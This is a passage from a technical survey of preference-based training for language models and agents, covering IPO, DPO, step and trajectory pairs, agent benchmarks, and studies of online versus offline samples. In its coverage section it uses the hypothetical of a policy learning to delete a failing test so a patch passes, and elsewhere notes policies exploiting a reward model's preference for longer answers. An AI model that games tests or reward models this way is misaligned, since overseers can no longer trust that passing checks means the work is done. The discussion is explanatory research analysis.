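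With $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's target gap is 5. The early stage in the table has a gap of 3 and the later stage a gap of 7, so both have an IPO loss of 4. IPO training would widen the first gap and narrow the second, whereas DPO would keep widening both. If 70% of people prefer one response, the target gap is 2 for IPO and about 8.5 for DPO. If everyone prefers it, the target is 5 for IPO, while DPO has no finite target. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) cites a small artificial experiment in which DPO overfitted in this way and IPO didn't.

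IPO doesn't prevent likelihood displacement. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the IPO loss controls the gap between the two log-ratios but doesn't constrain each response's own probability. Log-ratios of −5 for the preferred response and −10 for the rejected one would give zero loss. The fixed target can also be too small. If the reference policy makes the rejected response more than $e^5 \approx 148$ times as likely as the preferred one, a policy with zero IPO loss still gives the rejected response the higher probability. This follows from the analysis in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024).

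IPO can handle preferences that form a cycle because it doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model, according to *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025). The benefit is limited, though. In the earlier cycle of runs A, B and C, each run wins half its comparisons against an even mixture of the three, so IPO would give all three the same reward too.

### Masking what the environment wrote

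For an agent, the response becomes a trajectory $\tau$. As in the policy gradient, the environment's probabilities drop out, here because they are the same under $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$\log \frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)} = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The training code masks the environment's tokens, meaning it leaves them out of the sum. Without masking, the language model also learns to predict error messages and web pages, and to avoid those in the rejected run.

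Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, measured the effect of masking on models that solved mathematics problems by writing Python and reading the results. Masking raised the accuracy of Gemma-1.1-7B, a small Google model, from 81.7% to 83.9% on school-level problems and from 48.9% to 51.2% on competition problems. All four models did better with masking, by one to two and a half points.

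Their training was online in that it collected new samples and interacted with a code interpreter, but it had only three rounds. In each round, the model attempted about 20,000 problems 30 times each. The researchers checked the final answers automatically, without human labels, and paired a correct attempt with an incorrect attempt at the same problem. Gemma's accuracy on the school-level problems rose from 77.5% to 81.5%, 82.5% and then 83.9%. These results came from runs that updated the reference policy after each round. With the original reference throughout, accuracy reached only 79.9%.

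### Why luck doesn't cancel

Masking is enough only if the environment is deterministic, so that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Xiong and colleagues show why. Let $V(s)$ be the value of a situation under the best policy, counting both future reward and future KL penalty, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ there. At each step, the relation between policy and reward has the same form as for a single response:

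$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$$

Before the last step, $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected value of the next situation, $\mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})]$. At the last step, $T$, it is the reward. Adding up all the steps gives

$$R(\tau) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + V(s_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Big(V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big)$$

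$V(s_1)$ corresponds to $\beta \log Z(x)$ and cancels when both runs start from the same situation. The last sum measures luck, meaning how much better or worse each new situation was than the agent could have expected. In a deterministic environment, every term is zero. Otherwise, the terms differ between the two runs and don't cancel, so DPO attributes them to the agent's choices.

Suppose an agent has to book a flight and earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds. Airline A has seats on 90% of days and airline B on 10%. In one run, the agent tries A, finds the flight full and fails. In the other, it tries B, finds a seat and succeeds. The second run's reward is higher by 1, but luck, meaning the reward minus the expected reward for that airline, contributed $0.9 - (-0.9) = 1.8$ to this difference. The agent's choice contributed $1 - 1.8 = -0.8$, so the agent made the worse choice in the preferred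 run.

More data would help here, because A would win far more comparisons than B, but it doesn't always help. For example, a coding agent might have to choose between backing up a database before updating it, for a reward of 0, and skipping the backup. Skipping it saves time and earns 2 in 90% of runs, but in the other 10% the update fails and destroys the user's data, for a reward of −50. The average reward for skipping is −3.2. Yet under the Bradley-Terry model, people comparing individual runs would prefer the run without a backup about 79% of the time ($0.9 \times \sigma(2)$, plus a negligible contribution from the failed runs). DPO would learn to skip the backup however many pairs it had, because a comparison doesn't record how badly the loser did.

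Code interpreters and repositories with reliable tests are close to deterministic, but live websites, human users and sandboxes with random timeouts are not. Xiong and colleagues suggest training a value model to estimate the luck terms and correcting each pair for them. This would bring back a part that DPO removed, and they acknowledge that it blurs the line between DPO and ordinary reinforcement learning.

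### Pairs of whole trajectories

The simplest preference data for agents pairs a good run with a bad run at the same task. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) introduced an influential early method for learning from such pairs, exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO), in *Trial and Error*. They first trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to imitate expert trajectories. The model then attempted each training task once, and they paired its attempt with the expert's if the scores differed. They trained the model on these pairs with the DPO loss, masking the observations, and could repeat the process with new attempts.

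The tests covered a simulated online shop (WebShop), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld). The scores came from the environments, not from human judges. The table gives average rewards out of 100, and "new" marks tests on variations absent from training.

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ScienceWorld, new | ALFWorld | ALFWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
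| Imitation only | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Imitation plus own successes | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

ETO gained most on new science tasks, where adding the model's own successes barely helped. This suggests that the model learned things from its failures that it didn't learn from its successes. PPO collapsed on ALFWorld, which shows how fragile online training could be in 2024, but one poorly performing set-up isn't evidence against on-policy methods in general.

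Repeating the cycle soon stopped helping. Scores on WebShop and ScienceWorld improved for two rounds and began to fall after the third. On ALFWorld, the second round already left the model worse than imitation alone. Song and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since every round used the same tasks and the same expert runs. ETO also needed a model that was already competent. When they applied it to the untrained model without expert runs, the WebShop score fell from 17.9 to 12.5. When they first trained the model to imitate its own successful runs, the score rose to 48.4, and training on preference pairs then added about three points.

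A preference between two trajectories doesn't show which actions made one better than the other. Training on the pair credits every action in the preferred run, including a pointless search, and penalizes every action in the rejected run, including the correct ones before the mistake.

*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) changes how much each step counts. Its method, DMPO, constrains which situations and actions the agent visits overall, not just its choice in each situation. The aim is to steer an agent that has strayed back towards situations the expert runs cover. In the resulting loss, the log-ratio at step $t$ of a run with $T$ steps has the weight

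$$\alpha_t = \frac{\gamma^{t-1}\,(1-\gamma^{T-t+1})}{1-\gamma^{T}}$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.95$ and 30 steps, the first action has a weight of 1, the fifteenth 0.35 and the last 0.014. This weighting makes sense if early choices determine the rest of the run, but it would be a poor fit if the agent's only serious mistake is at the last step, such as overwriting the user's file.

### Pairs of single steps

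Developers can instead compare two actions that follow the same history. The value $V(s)$ is then the same for both and cancels exactly:

$$Q(s,a_c) - Q(s,a_r) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_c \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_c \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_r \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_r \mid s)}$$

This also holds in a random environment, because $Q$ is an average over everything that might happen next. Step pairs therefore solve both the luck problem and the credit problem, provided the $Q$ values are known.

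Estimating the actions' success rates takes many rollouts. Suppose one action leads to success 60% of the time and the other 50%. If the developer runs one rollout from each and the results differ, the better action wins only 60% of the time. With 100 rollouts from each, it wins about 92% of the time, but that requires 200 rollouts for one pair.

To build step pairs, Song and colleagues replayed the expert's first steps, let the model choose the next action, and judged that action by the run's final reward. With the same settings as for whole trajectories, the WebShop score fell from 63.1 to 8.3. Gentler settings kept it at 62.8, still slightly below imitation alone. Song and colleagues suspect that they estimated the actions' quality too inaccurately.

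People would struggle to supply the labels instead. They often disagree about where a failed run went wrong, and judging an action before seeing its consequences is probably even harder.

*Agent Q* (Putta, Mills and colleagues, 2024) uses tree search to better estimate the value of each action. At each web page, the model proposes several actions and a copy of the base model ranks them. The search tries a promising action, continues until the task ends, and uses the result to update the average success rate of every action it took. An action's score combines that average with the ranking. Two actions on the same page become a preference pair if their scores differ by more than a threshold.

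The researchers tested this with Llama-3-70B on OpenTable, a live restaurant booking site. They used GPT-4V, a vision model, to judge from a screenshot and the history whether each booking had succeeded.

| Training | Success on OpenTable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.6% |
| Imitation of 600 successful runs | 67.2% |
| Then DPO on trajectory pairs | 71.8% |
| Or DPO on step pairs, search results only | 75.2% |
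| Or DPO on step pairs, search results and rankings | 81.7% |

On OpenTable, imitating successful runs produced 48.6 of the 63.1 points gained. Further training on the best step pairs added the other 14.5, while training on trajectory pairs instead added 4.6. On WebShop, step pairs were only 0.9 points better than trajectory pairs. Putta and colleagues attribute this smaller difference to WebShop's shorter tasks, since credit assignment matters more when a task has more actions. Tasks averaged 6.8 steps on WebShop and 13.9 on OpenTable.

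*Agent Q* describes DPO as suitable for agents because it needs no online rollouts, and says on-policy reinforcement learning "is not scalable to real interactive environments". The claim about scalability has held up poorly for sandboxes, where developers now train very large models with on-policy reinforcement learning. DPO avoids online rollouts only in the training step. To collect its preference pairs, Agent Q searched a live website on its own for a day, and a successful run ended with a click to complete the reservation. The researchers acknowledge that search needs a way to undo actions and could make many mistakes that are hard to reverse.

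Search takes many rollouts even where it is safe. *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models* (2024) allowed up to 30 search iterations per task to collect its step pairs. If each iteration takes one rollout, 2,000 tasks would need up to 60,000 rollouts, almost half as many as the example on-policy run.

### Methods from 2026

In *LiteCoder-Terminal*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied DMPO to command-line agents. They used language models to create 602 tasks, each with its own container and tests. A 4-billion-parameter model, already trained on expert runs, attempted each task twice. If one attempt passed a larger share of the tests than the other, they formed a preference pair. DMPO then improved the model on the two harder versions of Terminal Bench, where it had scored 4.8% and 21.5%. Collecting the data took 1,204 rollouts, about a hundredth as many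 as the example on-policy run.

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) combines trajectory pairs with step pairs without using tree search. The agent attempts a question four times, and the attempts are scored mainly on the answer and slightly on the number of steps and tool calls. The highest-scoring attempt becomes the preferred run, and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected run. An algorithm then matches steps from the two runs that have similar actions, tools and notes, and applies the DPO loss to each match. A further weight, $(1-p)^2$, reduces the influence of pairs that the policy already ranks correctly, where $p$ is the policy's probability of ranking the pair correctly. The weight is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.01 at $p = 0.9$.

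The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on GAIA (questions that need several tools), Bamboogle (questions that need several searches) and AIME 2024 (a mathematics competition). Flow-GRPO is a version of GRPO for agents.

| Training | GAIA | Bamboogle | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 58.4% | 16.7% |
| Trajectory pairs | 21.3% | 61.6% | 30.0% |
| Trajectory and step pairs | 36.2% | 76.0% | 43.3% |
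| The same, with less weight on easy pairs | 41.7% | 81.6% | 50.0% |
| Flow-GRPO | 33.1% | 69.6% | 40.0% |

Training on trajectory pairs alone did worse than GRPO, but adding step comparisons made it do better. This is the clearest evidence so far that coarse credit assignment is a serious weakness of trajectory-level DPO. However, the matched steps come from different histories, so $V(s)$ doesn't cancel. If the preferred run had already found the right document before the compared step, its action at that step also gets credit for finding it. The method works despite this bias, at least on fairly short tasks (training allowed only three turns).

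Truong and colleagues also prove a connection between DPO and GRPO. When one of four attempts passes, GRPO's advantages amount to comparing the successful attempt with each failure and averaging the results. DPO makes the same kind of comparison with different weights. They conclude that DPO gives the same direction of improvement without repeated on-policy sampling. But the proof assumes that the attempts come from the current policy, and their method generates four new attempts for each question. The method is therefore online in the sense that it trains on new samples, and its results don't show that stored pairs would work as well.

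### What stored pairs save and what they give up

The largest saving is waiting time, since training took less than a quarter of the six-minute on-policy update. With stored pairs, training doesn't have to wait for the slowest attempt, because the developer can collect runs for weeks on whatever machines are free. Two attempts at each of 2,000 tasks produce 4,000 trajectories. If the tasks require a customer's only real account, and so must run one at a time, this takes about 21 days, compared with 683 for the on-policy run.

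Human judgment also becomes more practical. At ten minutes per trajectory, people could judge all 4,000 in about 670 hours. The developer can reuse those judgments to try another value of $\beta$, switch from DPO to IPO, or restart after a bug, whereas an on-policy run would need new attempts each time. Xiong and colleagues also adapted KTO, a related method that needs no pairs, only a label of good or bad for each run. It did slightly worse than training on pairs for Gemma-1.1-7B, but it suits a deployed agent that attempts each task once.

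These savings shrink when a method needs many attempts to find good pairs. Xiong and colleagues generated about 1.8 million short trajectories over their three rounds, far more than the example on-policy run, and used one pair per problem. That was practical because a Python interpreter responds quickly. The same approach would be impractical for an agent that takes eight minutes per attempt.

Training on stored pairs is also more stable in one respect. The policy generates no outputs during training, so it can't find new ways to exploit a reward model. But it can still learn a false pattern from the pairs, such as a preference for long explanations, and likelihood displacement can push it towards behaviour that nobody has judged. An on-policy run would at least produce that behaviour during training, where a test or a person could catch it.

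The main disadvantage of training on stored pairs is the lack of exploration. Zhao and colleagues describe offline preference training as usually reshaping behaviour the model can already produce, using situations that came up in someone else's runs. If no stored run checks the monthly report after fixing the date-range bug, no pair can show that checking it is better. In *Agent Q*'s early WebShop tests, the model trained on trajectory pairs nearly always chose from the first page of search results and rarely looked at the second. Running the latest policy again reveals what it gets wrong, though it may still not try anything new.

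GRPO assigns credit just as coarsely, but it keeps drawing new attempts, so a pointless search will appear in failures as often as in successes and its effects will tend to cancel. With stored pairs, if the search happened to be in the preferred run, every pass over the data rewards it again. Step pairs avoid this, but the developer has to return to the same situation and try something else, which is easy with a saved container but often impossible on a live service.

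For a developer who can run only a few rollouts, the results support imitating successful runs first, then training on preference pairs from the resulting model for one or two rounds. Step pairs are worth the extra rollouts when tasks are long and snapshots are easy to take. If a task depends heavily on chance, it is better to try each choice several times than once. Rare disasters need a separate penalty because comparisons will give them too little weight. If the log-probability of the preferred runs falls while the margin keeps growing, that is a reason to stop and inspect the policy's behaviour.

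## How much performance is lost when the samples are not fresh

Training on stored preference pairs avoids most of the waiting in an on-policy update, but the policy then learns from responses it no longer generates. Researchers have measured the resulting loss in performance for chatbots by training the same model on old samples and on new ones. A policy that never gets new samples ends up much worse than one that gets them at every update, but a policy that gets them every five or ten updates can perform nearly as well.

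The studies define "offline" differently. Some keep the responses fixed, while others let the policy generate new responses and keep only the human judgments fixed.

### The same loss on old and new samples

Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran an early controlled comparison, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024). They trained language models of 770 million parameters with the IPO loss on four sets of preference data about summaries and chatbot replies. The offline runs took their pairs from the stored data. In the online runs, the current policy wrote two new responses to each prompt, and a preference model picked the better one. That preference model had learned from the same stored data, so the online runs had fresh samples but no new information about preferences.

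A model with 11 billion parameters was used in place of human judges, both to label the stored pairs and later to measure how often each trained policy beat a fixed baseline. Policies were compared at equal KL divergence from the starting model, because a policy that has moved further has had more chance both to improve and to exploit errors in its training signal. In both online and offline runs, the win rate rose at first and then fell as the policy moved away from the starting model. At equal divergence, the online policies generally won more often. The best online results were also better than the best offline results on all four datasets, even though the offline results came from a sweep of hyperparameters and the online ones from a single setting.

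Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations.

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New samples cover more kinds of response | Save the online samples, shuffle them and train offline on them | Little improvement, except on one dataset |
| The stored responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the finished online policy | Win rates stayed low |
| Offline policies are worse at ranking responses | Compare ranking accuracy with win rate | Little correlation |
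| The type of loss is at fault | Imitate the preferred response instead | The gap remained on most datasets |
| The models are too small | Train policies of up to 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

None of the five explained the gap by itself. The shuffling test is the most informative, because the offline learner saw the same pairs that had produced the better policy, but in a different order. An online run begins with the starting model's typical mistakes and moves on to subtler ones as the policy improves. After shuffling, the learner may have to choose between two advanced responses before it can write either. Performance held steady under light shuffling, then dropped sharply as the order became more random.

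The test with better responses probably failed for a similar reason. Suppose an expert programmer writes both patches in every pair, and the preferred one merely has a clearer variable name. A model that still gets the date comparison wrong learns nothing about that mistake from these pairs. Offline training worked better when the starting model had written at least one response in each pair.

The results partly supported the ranking hypothesis. The preference model ranked pairs more accurately than the policies did. But the offline policies ranked the stored pairs correctly 60% to 70% of the time, compared with less than 50% for the online policies, which wrote better responses. A developer who compares policies only by their ranking accuracy on stored pairs could therefore choose the worse one.

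Coverage was a better explanation when the loss imitated preferred responses. With that loss, offline training on the shuffled online samples did about as well as online training. But a developer can get those samples only by running online training first.

### Refreshing the samples every few updates

If light shuffling does no harm, the policy may not need new samples at every update. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the DPO loss. A copy of the model wrote the responses and received the latest weights every $s$ updates. Training is fully online in the samples sense when $s = 1$, offline when the copy never receives new weights, and semi-online in between.

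Even the offline samples came from the model that training started with, so they were fresh at the first update and became staler as the model changed. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of staleness better than one that uses another model's responses.

For general instructions, a frozen reward model scored the responses, and DPO trained on the best and worst. For mathematics, a program checked the answers. No run used new human labels. GPT-4 judged the replies on the AlpacaEval test, and GPT-4o judged those on Arena-Hard. Math500 scores are the percentage of mathematics problems solved.

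| Training | New samples | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 updates | – | – | 58.9 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 updates | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 5 updates | 78.7 | 49.8 | – |
| Online DPO | Every update | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | Every update | 75.2 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

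On AlpacaEval, refreshing the samples every ten updates recovered 95% of the difference between offline and fully online DPO. On Math500, even samples up to 99 updates old caused no measurable loss, since the differences among the methods with fresher samples were within the margin of error. The difference between the two algorithms was much smaller than the difference between either one and offline DPO, and each scored higher on one of the two chat tests.

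The results on Arena-Hard are less reassuring, because refreshing every ten updates recovered only 39% of the difference, though refreshing every five recovered 95%. The researchers also found that refreshing every 100 updates ($s = 100$) was too unstable for general instructions. That task had only 1,000 prompts, which training went through in 32 updates, so the policy would have seen each prompt about three times between refreshes.

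No single refresh interval is safe for every training run, because an update with a high learning rate moves the policy further than one with a low rate. Ten updates in one run may make the samples as stale as a hundred in another. It would be better to monitor the KL divergence between the current policy and the policy that generated the samples.

Training on fresh samples also caused problems. In mathematics, the outputs of the online and semi-online policies became much less varied, which leaves less for later training to explore. In some runs with a fixed reference policy, their responses also collapsed to a very short length. With general instructions, responses grew longer because the reward model gave longer ones higher scores. The researchers chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward, and AlpacaEval also adjusts for length, but some of the gain may still come from producing what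 a model scores highly rather than what people prefer.

For an agent, semi-online training would reduce waiting time but not the number of rollouts. The example run of 1,000 updates waits for the slowest attempt 1,000 times. If it refreshed every ten updates, it could run 1,280 attempts at a stretch and would wait only 100 times. It would still need 128,000 attempts in total and carry the same risk of harm on a live service. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest semi-online training for agents because it reduces waiting, but they didn't test it on any.

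Their experiment also does not show how well GRPO performs when trained on old samples. They ran GRPO only on fresh samples because they saw no clear theoretical justification for its usual correction with importance ratios.

### When the judgments are fresh too

In both studies, every judgment during training came from a frozen model or a program. In the Google DeepMind paper *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) instead varied the age of the labels. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model under four regimes, collecting choices between two responses in batches of 64.

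| Regime | Who writes the responses to compare | When training uses the new choices |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Once, after all choices are in |
| Periodic | The latest policy, replaced every 400 batches | Every 400 batches, retraining both models from the start |
| Online | The current policy | After every batch |
| Information-directed | The current policy, with the system picking the most informative pair | After every batch |

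In the offline regime of *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, the policy still writes new responses, and a frozen reward model scores them. Tang and colleagues would call that regime online. This baseline already has the fresh samples that gave Tang's online runs their advantage, so the two papers measure different performance losses.

The information-directed regime is designed to avoid asking people for uninformative comparisons. The policy writes sixteen responses to each prompt. The reward model has 100 small additional networks, whose predictions agree where the data have settled a question and differ where they haven't. The system asks people to compare the pair of responses on which these predictions vary most. When the prompt asked for the sentiment of a comment about drinking water, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative pair was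 "positive" and "Neutral".

With fewer than 20,000 choices, the information-directed regime matched the offline regime with 200,000. The periodic and online regimes also did much better than the offline one, but the tenfold reduction in choices comes from the whole information-directed system, which includes a new way to choose pairs as well as fresher labels.

It also includes a small change to the policy update. If $p$ is the predicted probability that a response beats its rival, the policy adjusts the response's probability in proportion to

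$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

Without the small constant $\epsilon$, which the researchers call an affirmative nudge, performance improved for a while and then collapsed. They don't explain why the nudge works. Lowering the probability of losing responses may shift it to responses outside the pair, as in likelihood displacement, and the nudge may keep a little more of it on text the policy has written.

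The paper's headline figure of a 1,000-fold saving is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted each regime's win rate after $n$ choices with the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. They then projected that a million choices under the information-directed regime would match a billion under the offline one. The offline experiments stopped at about 200,000 choices, so the projection follows that curve 5,000 times beyond the data. Small errors grow at that distance. Going from 20,000 to a million choices multiplies the information-directed data by 50, and the projection multiplies the matching offline data by 5,000, or about $50^{2.2}$. If the true exponent were 1.9, the saving would be about 340-fold.

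A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated all of these choices. Its judgments don't vary with fatigue or changing standards, and its preferences never form a cycle. The same simulator also judged the final policies, so a policy that had learned its quirks would have scored well. Requesting feedback on doubtful cases could work less well with real people, who may disagree most about those cases.

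Asghari and colleagues leave agents to future work, but if the tenfold saving carried over, it would reduce 200,000 comparisons to 20,000. With two runs per comparison and ten minutes to judge each run, judging time would fall from about 67,000 hours to 6,700. Even with 64 people each comparing one pair per batch, the 20,000 comparisons would take 312 batches and add 104 hours of waiting.

### What the old samples don't cover

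Why should new responses help if they bring no new human judgments? One answer is that old samples say nothing about the places the policy has moved to. In 2024, Song, Swamy and colleagues, in *The Importance of Online Data*, made this precise with the idea of coverage. Let $\mu$ be the policy that wrote the stored responses, and let $C$ be the largest value of $\pi(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$ over all prompts and responses. If $e(y)$ is the error in a response's learned reward, then

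$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[e(y)^2\big] \;\le\; C\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[e(y)^2\big]$$

Suppose the average squared error on the stored responses is 0.01. If the new policy makes no response more than 20 times as likely as before, the average squared error on its responses is at most 0.2. If it makes some response 100,000 times as likely, the bound rises to 1,000, which is too large to be useful.

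Song and colleagues prove that offline methods such as DPO and IPO need global coverage, which means a limit on $C$ for every possible policy. Online methods need only local coverage, which means a limit for policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting model. This is enough because online methods measure the divergence on the policy's own samples and can penalise it there, while DPO controls it only on the stored responses.

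Their counterexample has three possible responses, of which the starting model writes only two. The earlier case of a patch that deletes the failing test gives a version with numbers. Suppose the starting model writes patch A or patch B nearly every time, equally often, and deletes the failing test once in a million attempts. DPO then lowers A and B to 45% each, which leaves its loss unchanged and 10% for deleting the test. An online method, however, would produce the deletion in one sample out of ten, and each time the KL term would charge it

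$$\beta \log \frac{0.1}{0.000001} \approx 11.5\,\beta$$

In the original counterexample, the starting model never writes the third response, so the divergence is infinite.

The local condition is still demanding. In this example, the KL divergence is only about 1.06, even though one response has become 100,000 times as likely. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a small divergence doesn't guarantee good coverage, so they have to assume both.

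They also propose a compromise, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which trains on stored pairs with the DPO loss and computes the KL penalty on new samples that need no labels or scores. HyPO beat DPO in tests of summarization and general chat. A chatbot can easily generate unscored samples, but an agent would still have to run rollouts in an environment.

Coverage can't be the whole explanation, because the shuffled data in Tang's experiment contained every response the online policy had trained on and still gave worse results. The choice of pairs also affects how fast a policy learns. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, analysed DPO in an idealised setting with a short list of responses and exact gradients. Drawing pairs uniformly covers every response equally, and at the rate their bound guarantees, an error of 0.1 would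 shrink to about 0.059 after one update and 0.035 after two. When they mixed in pairs that compare a response the policy has come to favour with one it has come to avoid, the error fell quadratically, roughly from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.0001.

In their framework, plain on-policy DPO and ordinary offline DPO both fall under the slower, uniform method. The faster method needs the current policy to choose contrasting pairs. Its advantage shrinks when gradients are noisy, as they are in real training, but a practical version still beat ordinary DPO by more than 7.4% on a safety dataset.

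A developer may be able to choose initial data that helps in later rounds. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of preferences, that a developer can compute, before training, a fixed sampling rule that gives near-optimal coverage in all later rounds. The proof combines this rule with samples from the latest policy, so the rule reduces the need for exploration but does not replace fresh data.

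### When checking is easier than writing

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) start from the same puzzle in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. A reward model trained on stored pairs can't hold more information about people's preferences than the pairs do, and sampling from the policy adds no human judgments. They prove that, under idealised assumptions, online and offline training have the same best policy.

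Suppose 75% of people prefer patch A to patch B, the starting model writes each half the time, and $\beta = 1$. A reward model learns a score difference of $\log 3 \approx 1.1$, and the best policy for those scores writes A 75% of the time, three times as often as B. DPO fits the same difference directly and also reaches 75%. The proof that the two methods agree assumes that training finds the exact optimum and that the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of rewards.

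Real training gave a different result. The researchers trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss and the same hyperparameters throughout. In the online version, the starting policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model picked the best and the worst for training. The online version had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than the offline version, however much of the preference data the researchers used. Even a policy that had already finished offline DPO improved when it trained on new summaries of its own, ranked by the reward model, although the reward model had learned from the same preference pairs as the policy.

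If extra samples merely made the optimisation easier, more prompts should have helped, but nearly tripling the number of prompts changed almost nothing. Differences in regularisation couldn't explain the gap either, because both versions used the same regulariser.

Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a response is often simpler than writing one, which they call a generation-verification gap. In a maze, for example, a model can recognise a good route by checking that the route reaches the exit without passing through a wall. To produce a good route from any starting point, it has to know the right direction in every cell, or 100 separate facts in a 10-by-10 maze. A limited set of preferences may be enough to learn the rule for judging routes but not all the directions. Reinforcement learning can then work out the directions from the rule, whereas DPO has to learn them from the preferences.

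Their results fit this account. Reward models predicted preferences in held-out pairs better than policies of the same size trained on the same data. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

The researchers then removed the gap in two ways. In the first test, the model wrote summaries of only two words, so writing one was hardly more complex than judging it. Online training gained at most about one percentage point. This result would also fit the coverage explanation, because there are far fewer two-word summaries for the data to cover. In the second test, the summaries were of normal length, but the reward measured word overlap with a particular human-written summary. A model would have to know that summary to judge the overlap, and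 could then simply copy it. Online training gained nothing here. The coverage explanation doesn't obviously predict this result, so the second test is stronger evidence for the researchers' explanation.

The benefit of fresh samples therefore depends on how well they are scored. Asghari and colleagues found that online updates without a reward model did only a little better than offline training. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) proves that either RLHF or DPO can do better, depending on which model is limited. If the policy is too limited to represent the ideal behaviour but the reward model can represent the true reward, RLHF can beat DPO, and giving DPO online samples may not close the gap. If only the reward model is limited, DPO can beat RLHF. This could happen if the reward model is given only the final patch, while DPO trains on people's verdicts on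 whole trajectories.

Swamy and colleagues predict that fresh samples will matter even more for agents, because long tasks need planning. This is plausible when trajectories are easy to check, as with a good test suite, but less so when a person needs two hours to find the errors in one.

### What is known about agents

All these experiments measure the value of fresh samples for single replies, which a model can write in seconds and without side effects. An agent's samples are much harder to collect, but they may also go out of date faster. If the current policy would choose a different action from the old one at 2% of steps, it would match an entire 50-step trajectory from the old policy only about 36% of the time ($0.98^{50}$).

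The most direct comparison on agents is in the *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), from a phone manufacturer, which describes an agent that operates phone apps by tapping and typing. Starting from the same model, which had been trained to imitate expert-checked runs, the team tried reinforcement learning on stored trajectories and on new ones. The new trajectories came from hundreds of real phones and emulators, and GRPO compared eight attempts at each instruction. Training on them was online in that it used fresh samples and live interaction, but it used no new human labels.

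| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 74.9% |
| Then reinforcement learning on stored trajectories | 73.9% |
| Or reinforcement learning on new trajectories | 82.0% |

Training on stored trajectories didn't help, while training on new ones added seven points. This fits the prediction of a larger gap for agents, but it is one result from one company, without margins of error. The stored and new trajectories probably also differed in more than freshness. When the company collected its data, people corrected some runs step by step and prepared instructions guided others, so the stored trajectories may never have resembled the policy's own behaviour. Offline DPO did improve Meta's chatbot, but it used samples from the starting model itself.

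*Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested conversations instead of tool use. The researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to solve mathematics problems with hints from a teacher, another language model that knew the answer. In the offline version, the starting model held one set of conversations and then learned to imitate the successful ones. In the online version, it kept holding new conversations and learned from them with GRPO. The researchers then tested the models on problems that a simulated user revealed piece by piece.

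| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 62.7% |
| GRPO on new single replies | 63.7% |
| Imitation of stored conversations | 67.1% |
| GRPO on new conversations | 69.9% |

Training on new conversations gave the best result, but training on old conversations helped far more than training on new single replies. In this test, using conversations therefore mattered more than using fresh samples. Freshness isn't the only difference between the two conversation methods, because GRPO learned from both successes and failures in the new conversations, while imitation learned only from successes in the old ones.

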